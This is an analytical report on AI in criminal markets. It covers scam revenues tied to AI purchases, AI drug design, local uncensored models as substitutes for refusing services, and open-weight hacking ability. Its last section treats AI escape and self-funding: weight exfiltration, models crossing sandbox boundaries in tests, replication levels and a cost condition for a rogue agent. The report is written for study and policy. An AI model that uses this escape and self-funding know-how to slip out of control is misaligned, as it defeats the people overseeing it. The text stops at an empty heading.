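Chainalysis compared scams that had paid known AI vendors in cryptocurrency with scams that had not. Burns Koven reported that those that had paid took an average of $3.2 million per operation, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the others. News reports often present this difference as the effect of AI.

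Operations that buy AI tools may take more money simply because they are larger. A compound with hundreds of workers is more likely than a lone scammer to spend $2,000 on a face-swap, and it would take more money even if both used the same software. A few giant operations could also raise the average, but they can't fully explain the gap, because the medians differed by even more. Median daily takings were $4,838 for operations that bought AI tools and $518 for those that didn't.

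Burns Koven's testimony also supports the objection. By the same kind of comparison, scams that bought ready-made phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as ordinary scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. It is much more likely that professional operations buy accounts in bulk and amateurs don't than that the accounts themselves multiply a scammer's income by 238. If size and professionalism can produce gaps that large, they could easily produce a gap of 4.5 times.

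The 4.5 figure could also be too low. The comparison group includes scammers who used free AI tools or paid for them by card, and if AI does raise takings, including them makes the measured gap too small. The figure therefore can't be read as either an upper or a lower limit on what AI adds.

A better test would follow the same scam operations before and after they bought a tool and compare them with similar operations that didn't buy one. In the one case for which Chainalysis has published the timing, a wallet received money from a pig-butchering scam three days after paying for AI software. Scammers usually need longer than that to win a stranger's trust, so this one had probably started working on the victim before buying the software. The software may have helped with the last step, or it may have made no difference.

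Other figures measure how common AI has become in scams. Chainalysis reported in May 2025 that 60% of the money sent to known scam wallets went to scammers who used AI, up from just over 20% in 2024 (Jakobson, *AI-Enabled Crypto Scams Explode 200% in a Year*). That share can rise without any increase in the total, because all of a big compound's takings can move into the AI category once it starts using one face-swap. TRM Labs found that the share of scam reports in which AI was part of the scam had risen about 13-fold since 2022. It also reported a 400-fold jump in AI-scam losses between two quarters of 2026, but warned that this came from a very small base and one unusually large report.

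The price of the tools makes a weaker claim quite plausible. A scam with average takings of $719,000 would cover the $2,496 for Haotian AI and one custom face if the software raised those takings by 0.35%, not counting the computer and the worker's time. Buying it can make sense even if it only occasionally keeps a victim from becoming suspicious, so its popularity with scammers doesn't prove that it has a large effect.

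AI could also raise profits by cutting costs, but none of these comparisons measure that effect. Ling Li, who co-wrote a book on the compounds, told Fortune that AI already writes and sends the first messages in some compounds and may eventually take over later stages. TRM Labs says the compounds still depend on many trafficked workers. Since the operators force these people to work, replacing them may save less in wages than replacing ordinary call-centre staff would.

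## Is there a market for AI help with designing drugs?

A designer drug acts like a banned drug but differs enough in its chemistry that the law may not cover it yet. Makers of these drugs could use AI to find new ones, and they might pay someone else for that help because reputable services refuse to assist with illegal drugs. There is much less evidence of anyone paying for this than of people paying for face-swaps or criminal chatbots.

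### Why makers want new compounds

Many drug laws ban only the drugs they list, so makers can sell a close relative of a banned drug until the government adds it to the list. That takes months to years, according to TechRound, a British technology site. Some governments ban whole families of drugs at once, but this can push makers towards less familiar drugs. China banned one family of synthetic opioids in July 2025, and laboratories then detected more drugs from a structurally different family, according to UNODC, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime.

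Governments also control many of the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, so criminal groups look for substitutes that have a different structure but do the same job. The trade therefore needs new ways to make existing drugs as well as new drugs.

Sellers of unapproved peptides and steroids serve different customers. Peptides are short chains of amino acids that some people inject to lose weight, build muscle or recover from injuries. The steroids are mostly synthetic relatives of testosterone. Many customers buy from these sellers because a doctor won't prescribe the product or no regulator has approved it. They usually want a particular substance they have read about, so the seller needs a good copy more than a new molecule. An athlete might pay for a steroid that drug tests don't detect, but most customers are never tested.

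### How many new drugs appear

Drug agencies call designer drugs new psychoactive substances (NPS). In 2025, laboratories first reported 50 of them to EUDA, the European Union's drugs agency, about one a week. That brought the number monitored in Europe to 1,050, according to Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe at a rate of one a week*.

The worldwide figures are higher. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counted 755 such substances on the market in 2024, 118 of them new. UNODC's earlier count for 2024, *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025), listed 688 substances, 101 of them new, so the totals for recent years can still rise as reports come in. By August 2026, laboratories had reported more than 1,500 substances to UNODC since its monitoring began.

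Most of this growth can be explained without AI. The UN total was 643 a decade ago and 1,446 when DT Next's *Internet a cookbook for the drug trade* reported it, an average of about 80 new drugs a year. Illicit chemists found many of those before useful AI design tools existed. The annual number has risen since 2022, when it was at a ten-year low, and AI tools spread over the same period. But new bans also encourage new drugs, and the counts aren't enough to separate the two causes.

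The size of the drug market is also a poor measure of demand for AI design. UN News (2026) reports that 331 million people used drugs in 2024, including 256 million who used cannabis, but the possible customers for AI design are the far smaller number of people who make synthetic drugs.

### Where AI help would be worth paying for

A new drug has to go through several stages before it earns anything, and the value of AI help differs between them.

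| Stage | What the maker needs | What AI could offer | Reason to pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A molecule with the right effect that no list covers | Many candidates, quickly | Weak, because published research is full of ideas |
| Synthesis | A workable process with ingredients the maker can get | Some of a skilled chemist's knowledge | Strongest, if the advice is reliable |
| Production | Equipment, materials and consistent batches | Help with faults | Limited, because most of the work is physical |
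| Testing | Knowledge of the drug's effects and dangers | Predictions of toxicity | Weak, because sellers can skip this stage |
| Sale | Customers, payment and delivery | Advertisements and translation | Weak, because ordinary AI services can do this |

Illicit drug makers already get designs for free. Laura Bohn, who develops opiate molecules for medical research, told DT Next that the internet is the drug trade's "cookbook", with thousands of papers on different molecules. In 2001 the chemist Alexandros Makriyannis published a cannabis-like molecule that he hoped would lead to a painkiller. Within several years, illicit makers had copied and altered it to make a dangerous street drug. Some scientists have since tried to predict which drugs will appear next so that the authorities can prepare, but makers can use those predictions too.

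Methods for making molecules are harder to find in publications than the molecules themselves. A published molecule may have no practical method, or the method may require ingredients the maker can't buy. A maker who can't solve this needs a chemist, who charges money and may talk to the police, so reliable AI advice could be worth a lot. Unreliable advice could leave the maker worse off, since a failed batch wastes materials and may injure someone.

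AI could help drug users most by improving toxicity testing. *From Algorithms to Assets* (2026), a review of AI in early drug development, reports several studies in which models predicted specific kinds of toxicity at least as well as conventional animal tests. A seller who cared about repeat customers might want such predictions, but would gain little by paying to develop a safer drug, because buyers can rarely tell what they have taken. The American standards institute NIST found five or more psychoactive substances in 42% of street samples containing one common opioid, up from 23% three years earlier.

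A drug maker can ask an ordinary chatbot to translate a product page or write to a shipping company, as long as the text doesn't reveal what the product is.

### Two early studies

The best-known evidence that AI can design such molecules comes from people trying to prevent harm.

Forensic laboratories often receive a powder that matches no drug on file. To help identify such powders, Skinnider and colleagues (2021) trained a generative model on known designer drugs and had it produce millions of similar chemical structures. A laboratory could then measure an unknown substance and look for generated structures that fit the measurements. The generated structures included most of the designer drugs that appeared after the training data ended.

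The University of British Columbia (UBC) announced the work and said that American, German, European and UN agencies were using the model, which a specialist data hub distributed securely. The study did not show which of the millions of structures would have the desired effect, that anyone could make them cheaply, or that criminals had used AI. If anything, the model's success suggests that human makers had been producing drugs similar to ones they already knew, which takes little invention.

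Ekins describes the second study in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, which reproduces much of the 2022 paper he wrote with Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi. His company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, had software that proposed medicines and marked down any it predicted would be toxic. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak about misuse at a conference on chemical and biological weapons, so the researchers made the software favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted were more toxic.

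Urbina and colleagues withheld details of the method, and nobody made or tested the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review that covers the case, concludes that the study showed how easily someone could redirect a design tool, but not that the molecules were as toxic as predicted. The study offers little evidence on whether a poisoner would want the help. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), von Csefalvay called the alarm unreasonable and remarked that the world already had enough chemical weapons.

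That objection is weaker for designer drugs. A poisoner gains little from a new agent if an old one works, while a drug maker may need a new product because the old one has become illegal. But the maker also needs a drug that people enjoy and will buy again, and predicting that is a different problem from predicting toxicity.

### What the tools can do in 2026

Design tools have improved since then and are becoming easier to run. *HybridMolGen* (2026) describes a molecule generator that balances several goals. The paper reports that 47.3% of its molecules shared a core structure with an approved drug, compared with 31.2% for an earlier method. It interprets this as a sign that the molecules were chemically reasonable, though resembling a medicine doesn't show that a molecule works.

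The same researchers name designer drugs as a possible misuse of their tool. They require it to screen out molecules it predicts to be toxic, and promise to release it with safety limits. They plan a version that needs less than 16 gigabytes of memory, an amount many home computers have. If tools like this become common, a drug maker with some training will have little reason to buy a list of candidate molecules from a criminal.

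Chemists disagree about how much such generators add. *The physics-AI dialogue in drug design* (2025) judged that they did not yet seem genuinely useful for inventing new molecules in real medicinal chemistry projects, although AI helped with other parts of the work. Progress has been fast since then, so this judgement may be out of date.

There has also been progress on synthesis. Google DeepMind and Molecule.one report that they invented a new chemical process "near-autonomously" and confirmed that it worked, according to Chemeurope's *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*. The project took 31 days and made it possible to produce drug-like structures, most of which two large commercial catalogues did not list in exactly that form. If AI can do this routinely, it could eventually help illicit makers with synthesis, the stage where they have most reason to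 pay for help. But two well-equipped companies did this work, and someone who rents an uncensored chatbot doesn't get their specialised software or expertise.

General models such as Claude and ChatGPT are easier to use than these tools because a customer can ask questions in ordinary language. They do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, at least in biology, but they may not do as well at helping with actual lab work.

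### A trial with laboratory novices

The largest experiment on this question was in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the providers' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

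The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made things worse, and it doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing.

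Other results leaned towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

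None of this measures drug design. The organisers chose the goals and supplied the laboratory, the materials and the target sequences. Nobody had to invent a molecule, find a chemical process for making it or judge what it would do to a person. The task closest to design was choosing the right pieces of DNA and the chemicals to join them, and the models often got this wrong.

The participants also poorly represent drug makers who employ a chemist. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from these models because they can spot a bad answer and know what to ask next. The trial is better evidence about beginners who hope a chatbot will replace practical skill. In mid-2025 those beginners would probably have been disappointed, even without refusals. Models have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence about what beginners would get now.

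### Is anyone buying?

Official statements are the main evidence that drug makers use AI. UN Geneva (2025) reported in March that the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the UN drug treaties, had warned that criminal groups use AI to find alternative chemicals for drug production. UN Geneva gave no example.

Lorraine Nolan, the head of EUDA, was more cautious when she spoke to the Financial Times in June 2026. She said that AI "definitely can be utilised" for designer chemistry and illegal drug production, because the methods that speed up the search for medicines also apply to illegal drugs. TechRound reported this as criminal networks already using AI to create new drugs, but named no network, arrest or product. *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη και ναρκωτικά* (2026), a fuller account of the interview on the Greek site Newsbeast, describes only what AI could do. EUDA evidently did not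 yet know how the illegal market uses AI. According to Коммерсантъ's *Наркотрафик идет в руку со временем* (2026), Nolan said the agency was working with other authorities and technology companies to assess this.

None of these accounts describes a sale, perhaps because few people want to buy such help, or because the authorities are bad at noticing such sales.

If people are selling AI help with designing drugs, it could well go undetected. A laboratory can work out the structure of a seized drug but can't tell whether a person or a program designed it. Prosecutors can usually convict a maker for producing or selling the drug, so they may never need to ask how it was designed. A molecule generator running on the maker's own computer would leave no record with an AI provider. Security companies watch criminal forums mainly for hacking and fraud tools, and could easily overlook a chemist's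 advertisement.

A large retail trade would be harder to miss, even with poor detection. Sellers of criminal chatbots and face-swaps need a steady supply of strangers as customers, so they advertise, and researchers find them through the advertisements. A seller of drug designs could avoid being found this way by dealing privately with a few producers, but would then have only those customers.

A rough calculation shows how small this market could be. If someone had paid $10,000 for AI design behind each of the 118 drugs that UNODC counted as new in 2024, the trade would have been worth about $1.2 million a year, less than the roughly $1.6 million a year that Haotian AI took in from its face-swapping software. At $100,000 each, it would have been worth about $12 million. These prices are assumptions, and the totals leave out failed projects and advice on ingredients. But the totals also assume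 that AI was behind every new drug and that every maker who used it paid a specialist seller, both of which are very unlikely.

Copying would also hold the price down. An illicit maker can't patent a new drug, and a competitor can buy a sample, have a laboratory analyse it and make the same drug. The first maker may have only a short time to earn back what the design cost.

Low demand is therefore the better explanation for the lack of evidence of a trade in AI drug design. It explains the lack of evidence of use much less well, because a drug maker with a chemist and a free design tool would not need to buy anything and would leave little to detect. Researchers could test for such use by checking each year's new drugs against older papers and patents. If more and more of them had no published predecessor, AI design would become a more likely source.

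## How well do models run on one's own hardware replace the services that refuse?

Local models can already replace reputable services for fake images and for much sexual role-play. For hacking, the best local models are roughly half a year behind the strongest closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private), and they need far more hardware than most people own. For drug design, specialised software and a laboratory matter more than the choice of chatbot.

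### What running a model takes

The user downloads a free program for running models and a model's weights, which often come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. After that, the model works without an internet connection.

Memory is usually the main obstacle. The processor has to reach the weights quickly, so most people need to fit them into the memory of a graphics card. Developers often publish the weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. The space they take up follows from simple arithmetic:

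Gigabytes for the weights = billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. The conversation takes up additional memory, which grows with its length.

Quantisation compresses a model by rounding each weight to fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model needs only 4 gigabytes. Rounding reduces accuracy, usually very little at 8 bits and more with fewer bits.

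Speed depends largely on how fast the machine can read its memory. A model normally writes one token at a time, and the processor has to read every weight used for each token. A card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second therefore can't run a 10-gigabyte model faster than 100 tokens a second. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, which makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need.

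Removing the refusals from an open-weight model costs very little.

### A small model at home

Google released Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, in April 2026. At 16 bits it needs 62 gigabytes of memory, which is more than any gaming card has. At 4 bits it needs 15.5 gigabytes and fits easily on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 gigabytes. The card reads about 1,800 gigabytes a second from memory, so it can run this model at no more than about 115 tokens a second. At a more realistic 50 tokens a second, an answer of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, takes 20 seconds.

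Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the price of the card at under $2,500 in August 2025, though the price may have changed since. Spread over three years, $2,500 is $69 a month. Someone who sends 100 requests a day would keep the card busy for about 17 hours a month and use less than $3 of electricity, assuming 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same 3,000 requests would cost $150 a month from a provider that charges 5 cents each. The home user saves money but gets a weaker model. The saving is smaller if they also have to buy the rest of the computer.

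In the same analysis, Epoch AI found that models that fit on this card were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any size. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, released in April 2025, correctly answered about 67% of a set of very hard science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024, and GPT-5 scored 85% in August 2025. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real work may be somewhat longer.

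### A leading model on a rented server

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in late August 2026, is far too big for a home computer. It has about 750 billion parameters and uses about 39 billion of them for each token. Spheron, which rents out graphics cards, calculates that the 8-bit version needs about 743 gigabytes of memory and fits on eight Nvidia H200s, data-centre cards with 141 gigabytes each. The 16-bit version needs 16 of these cards, according to APXML's hardware guide *GLM-5.3*.

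A user reported on the Hugging Face page *GLM-5.3-W4A8* that compressing most of the 8-bit version's weights to 4 bits cut its size from 704 to 372 gigabytes with no measurable loss of accuracy. The uploader ran that test, and it covered only a couple of measures.

Rental prices vary by company and contract, so the table assumes $3 an hour per card. The four-card row is calculated from the size of the compressed weights.

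| Version of GLM-5.3 | Size of weights | H200 cards | Cost per hour | Cost per month, running all the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | About 1,500 GB | 16 | $48 | About $35,000 |
| 8-bit | About 743 GB | 8 | $24 | About $17,500 |
| Mostly 4-bit | 372 GB | 4 | $12 | About $8,800 |

One person has little reason to rent such a server full-time. APXML lists hosted GLM-5.3 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. At that price, 3,000 requests a month, each with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, would cost about $55. Renting the eight-card server for only the 17 hours needed to answer them would cost about $400, or seven times as much. That would keep the requests away from an AI provider, but the rental company would still have a traceable account and payment.

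A seller can split the cost among customers. Renting the eight-card server full-time costs as much as about 320 such people together pay for a hosted service. The installation guide for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, suggests starting with 32 simultaneous requests on eight newer cards. If the rented server could also handle 32 at once, at 50 tokens a second each, it could serve up to 1,400 customers, provided their requests were spread evenly over day and night.

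The criminal chatbot whose source code leaked probably took in at most $10,000 a month, well below the server's $17,500 cost. This may be one reason its operator used a small model.

### What people leave exposed

Most local models are invisible to outsiders, but some owners accidentally or deliberately open theirs to the internet. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, researchers from the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys searched for servers running Ollama, a popular free program for local models. Over 293 days they found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations.

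These servers mostly ran models much smaller than GLM-5.3. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. At 4 bits, a model that size needs 4 to 7 gigabytes of memory and fits on an ordinary gaming card. Of the compression formats the researchers saw, 72% used 4 bits. More than half of the servers were on the kind of network home internet providers use.

At least 201 servers, or about 0.1%, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is higher, because the researchers could see only some of the instructions and would have missed models altered to work without them. People with something to hide also have good reason not to leave a server open. The 0.1% is therefore a poor measure of how many people run local models to avoid refusals.

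Exposed servers can also help offenders who have no hardware. Many accept requests without a password, and the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS considered these servers most useful for work that needs a lot of text, such as spam and phishing. The models are too weak for much else. An owner who noticed the traffic could also record it or switch the server off.

### Counting uncensored models

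In a 2025 study, Lin and colleagues tried to find out how many uncensored models were on Hugging Face. Testing every model was impractical. The site had about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and each took at least 10 minutes to install, so installing them one after another would have taken more than 13 years.

They looked instead at what each model was made from. People who upload a model often state which earlier model they built it from and which data they trained it on. The researchers used this information to build a graph linking each model or dataset to the ones made from it. They labelled 1,218 models and 89 datasets as uncensored and another 82 datasets as censored. A machine-learning program then used the links and the written descriptions to label the rest. For instance, a model built from an uncensored one using uncensored data was probably uncensored too.

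The graph contained 17,104 models, and the researchers used a program to identify 11,598 of them as uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84 of those, and all 84 were uncensored. The true error rate is therefore probably below about 3.5%, so up to about 400 of the 11,598 could be mislabeled. The test doesn't measure how many uncensored models the program missed.

The total also overstates the variety of models. Many are compressed copies of others or mixtures of two or more, so one popular model can account for many entries.

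The study reports more than 19 million downloads of one uncensored model, Mistral-7B-v0.1. This is a general base model that Mistral published for developers to build on. A base model has been trained to continue text but not to behave as an assistant, so it has never learned to refuse. It therefore meets the researchers' definition of uncensored, but students, companies and hobbyists use it for ordinary work. One person or automated system can also download it many times. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many offenders downloaded the model, or even how many people wanted one that doesn't refuse.

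The applications are better evidence of what people do with these models. The researchers examined 188 web applications, which used 543 models in total. Of these models, 173 were uncensored, and they traced back to 98 open-weight models. The researchers also found 229 free applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models, mainly for unrestricted chat and in some cases for erotic role-play.

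The 32 listings found on underground forums mostly concerned erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Some experienced members gave newcomers detailed help with building their own replacements for WormGPT and FraudGPT, so the sellers of those chatbots may have lost some customers. But the listings were far fewer than the 229 public applications, and much of the interest in these models seems to come from people who want unrestricted conversation or sexual fiction.

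Licences and removal from one site would do little to control the supply. At least a quarter of the open-weight models behind the web applications were used in breach of their licences. Hugging Face generally acted on an uncensored model only after a user reported it, and a third of the uncensored models in the study had already spread to five other hosting platforms.

### What offenders said in early 2026

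The forum members in Check Point Research's review of January and February 2026 were mostly disappointed with local models, so the seller of hacking tools who called local deployment a burden was expressing a common view. Members estimated costs of $5,000 to $50,000 and 3 to 12 months of training, so some of them were thinking of adapting a model to their own purposes as well as running one. They admitted that without this investment the models "hallucinate a lot", or make things up. They talked about further training but showed little sign of doing it, and their advice to each other was basic, such as writing requests in English.

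A test of a legitimate security research tool supported them. The tool's developers compared how well different models wrote code to exploit known weaknesses. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google consistently wrote code that compiled, for about $0.03 per weakness. The developers described the results from local models as "often broken".

The forum members' choice of models explains part of this. The uncensored models Check Point saw them installing were versions of open-weight models from 2023, which were long out of date by then. The members' complaints are good evidence of what people were getting from local models at the time, but weaker evidence of what the best open-weight models could have done.

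### Have newer models overtaken these complaints?

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable. They contrasted these models with DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, which drew enormous attention but which they thought nobody used for economically valuable work.

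Researchers usually express the remaining gap as the time open-weight models take to match what closed models could already do. Estimates of this lag vary with the kind of task and the models compared.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | General ability of models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability of the best open-weight models | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
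| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Positive Technologies and ITMO University | December 2026 | Open-weight models on hacking tasks | 5 to 13 months |

For its May estimate, Epoch AI combined many tests into a single score. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months. It grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025).

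Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models, so the comparison doesn't include them.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has the most detailed results on hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking encryption. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to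 step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2.

AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the model, so a real network would be harder for any model to attack.

The open-weight models were cheaper. A long attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro was a weaker attacker, but about 70 attempts with it cost as much as one with Opus. The open-weight models' safeguards did little to hinder the testers.

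AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months between open-weight and closed models for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July 2026. But it warned that its results didn't show whether open-weight models would match the big jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April. Other results suggest that the strongest closed models remain well ahead. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 together, they found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at developing exploits, according to The Decoder.

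By October, GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. It matched the scores the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Russian study that also examined the leaked criminal chatbot gave the widest range for this lag, 5 to 13 months, Коммерсантъ reported. These estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened since July.

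A model that lags by six months can still be capable of serious harm. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes some security fixes before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once. Skilled researchers ran this experiment, so a beginner might well have failed with the same model. Even so, the exploits are much better than the "often broken" code of a few months earlier.

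The forum complaints are therefore out of date for someone who can run or rent the largest open-weight models. They probably still apply to many people who have only a home computer and want help with advanced hacking. A beginner who installs an old uncensored model because a forum post recommends it will still get much the same poor results.

### Which customers need the strongest models

The lag affects only customers who need the latest models, and makers of fake images mostly don't need them. The original Stable Diffusion has about a billion parameters, and the first version of Flux has 12 billion. Flux's main model needs about 6 gigabytes of memory when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, so either can run on many gaming graphics cards. Volunteers on 4chan and customers of Haotian AI already make fakes on their own computers.

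A person who can run a model on their own hardware doesn't need a reputable service, so improving that service's refusals won't affect them. Many people still pay for a website because it is easier. At $0.64 a picture, a customer would have to buy about 3,900 fakes to spend as much as a $2,500 graphics card costs. People who already own a suitable card would save money from the start, so skill and convenience matter more to them than price.

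Small models can also handle erotic role-play, since an invented conversation doesn't need to be factually correct. Better models can keep more of the story in context and write more convincingly, which gives services such as Muah.AI something to sell besides the lack of refusals.

Customers who want help with hacking differ much more in how capable a model they need. Even a small local model can write a passable phishing email or a simple script, but finding an unknown weakness in well-protected software, or carrying an attack through a large network, still requires the best models. Defenders with early access to a new closed model can also use it to find and fix weaknesses before an open-weight model reaches the same level, which leaves fewer for attackers who rely on local models to exploit.

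But a customer whose requests are refused can't use the best closed model's full capabilities. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5% of high-risk security requests because it refused nearly all the rest. An open-weight model that is six months behind but always answers may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger model that refuses. So the measured lag overstates what offenders lose by leaving a reputable service, unless they can get around its refusals or obtain vetted access.

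Specialised molecule generators can propose new drugs without a general chatbot, but making them also takes chemicals, equipment and practical skill. In the biology trial with laboratory novices, even the leading closed models made no clear difference to how many people finished the work.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones in chemistry is also unknown. AISI tested only hacking and warned against generalizing its results to other abilities. A chemist who knows what to ask might do nearly as well with a good open-weight model as with a closed one, while a beginner would probably fail with either.

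## Could an AI outside human control pay its own running costs?

A modest income could now cover the computing costs of one capable AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself). It is much less clear that an agent could earn that income without help. In the best-known cases so far, people supplied the accounts, the customers or the starting money.

### How an AI could leave human control

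In this section, an AI is rogue if nobody can still direct it or stop its spending, even if it is trying to do what its maker asked. The term often means a very capable system that has escaped and pursues its own goals, as in Marino and Juels's *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2026), but for the question of funding, an AI's goals matter less than whether anyone controls it.

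An AI could get outside human control by copying its weights out of the developer's systems and running elsewhere. Models sometimes cross boundaries in tests. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and most of the tasks were impossible without leaving it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used logins or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. Escaping and continuing to run would take much more than using a stray password, because the model would have to move hundreds of gigabytes of weights to another computer and pay to rent it.

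Thieves could also steal a model's weights. They would control the stolen model at first, so it would become rogue only if they lost or gave up control of it.

Deliberate release is the easiest route, because anyone can download an open-weight model and build an agent on it. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) concentrate on this case, imagining a developer who launches an agent to make money or as an experiment, then loses interest or disappears. The developer might let each copy of the agent keep its earnings, take a share of each copy's surplus, or have all the copies share a wallet. Qu and colleagues expect the versions that pay the developer to come first. With a shared wallet, the developer can still stop the copies by emptying it, so they aren't rogue until the developer walks away.

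### What the AI would have to do

The usual name for the necessary skills is autonomous replication and adaptation. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, say an AI system has this capability to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
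- install its weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and try another

Kinniment and colleagues chose not to include the ability to escape in the definition, because someone else might leak or steal the weights, and the AI would then need only the other skills.

Qu and colleagues arrange similar abilities into four levels, which differ in what it would take to stop the agent.

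| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Long tasks, using accounts and computing that a person supplies | That person ends the program or cancels the accounts |
| 2. Self-funded | Holds money and pays its own costs | The host shuts down its server, however much money it has |
| 3. Replicating | Rents new servers and starts copies on them | Shutdowns that outpace the new copies |
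| 4. Adaptive | Also changes its methods and code when platforms or markets change | No single company or government can do it alone |

### The self-funding condition

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue at least equals its operating costs over the same period:

Expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + failed attempts

Inference is the cost of running the model. Tools are other paid services the agent uses, and cloud covers server rental and storage. Transactions are the fees for moving cryptocurrency. The last term is the computing the agent wastes on errors and repeated attempts. An agent that runs its own model on a rented server pays for inference through the rent, so the sum should include the rent only once.

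The cost of inference depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A long job with 10 million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $120 at that price, compared with about $18 on the open-weight GLM-5.3 at the hosted price. In both cases the agent would depend on a company that can close its account.

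Because expected revenue is an average, an agent can meet the condition and still run out of money. Suppose its server costs $17,500 a month and it earns $60,000 about once every three months. It makes a profit over time, but if the first payment comes late and it has no savings, it loses the server. Qu and colleagues therefore assume the agent keeps a reserve.

They also argue that an agent doesn't have to earn money all the time, because it could run only when work is available. This is plausible as far as storage costs go, since keeping the 743 gigabytes of GLM-5.3 in ordinary cloud storage would cost about $15 a month at two cents per gigabyte. But the agent would still need a small program running somewhere to detect available work and restart it.

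### What a rented server costs

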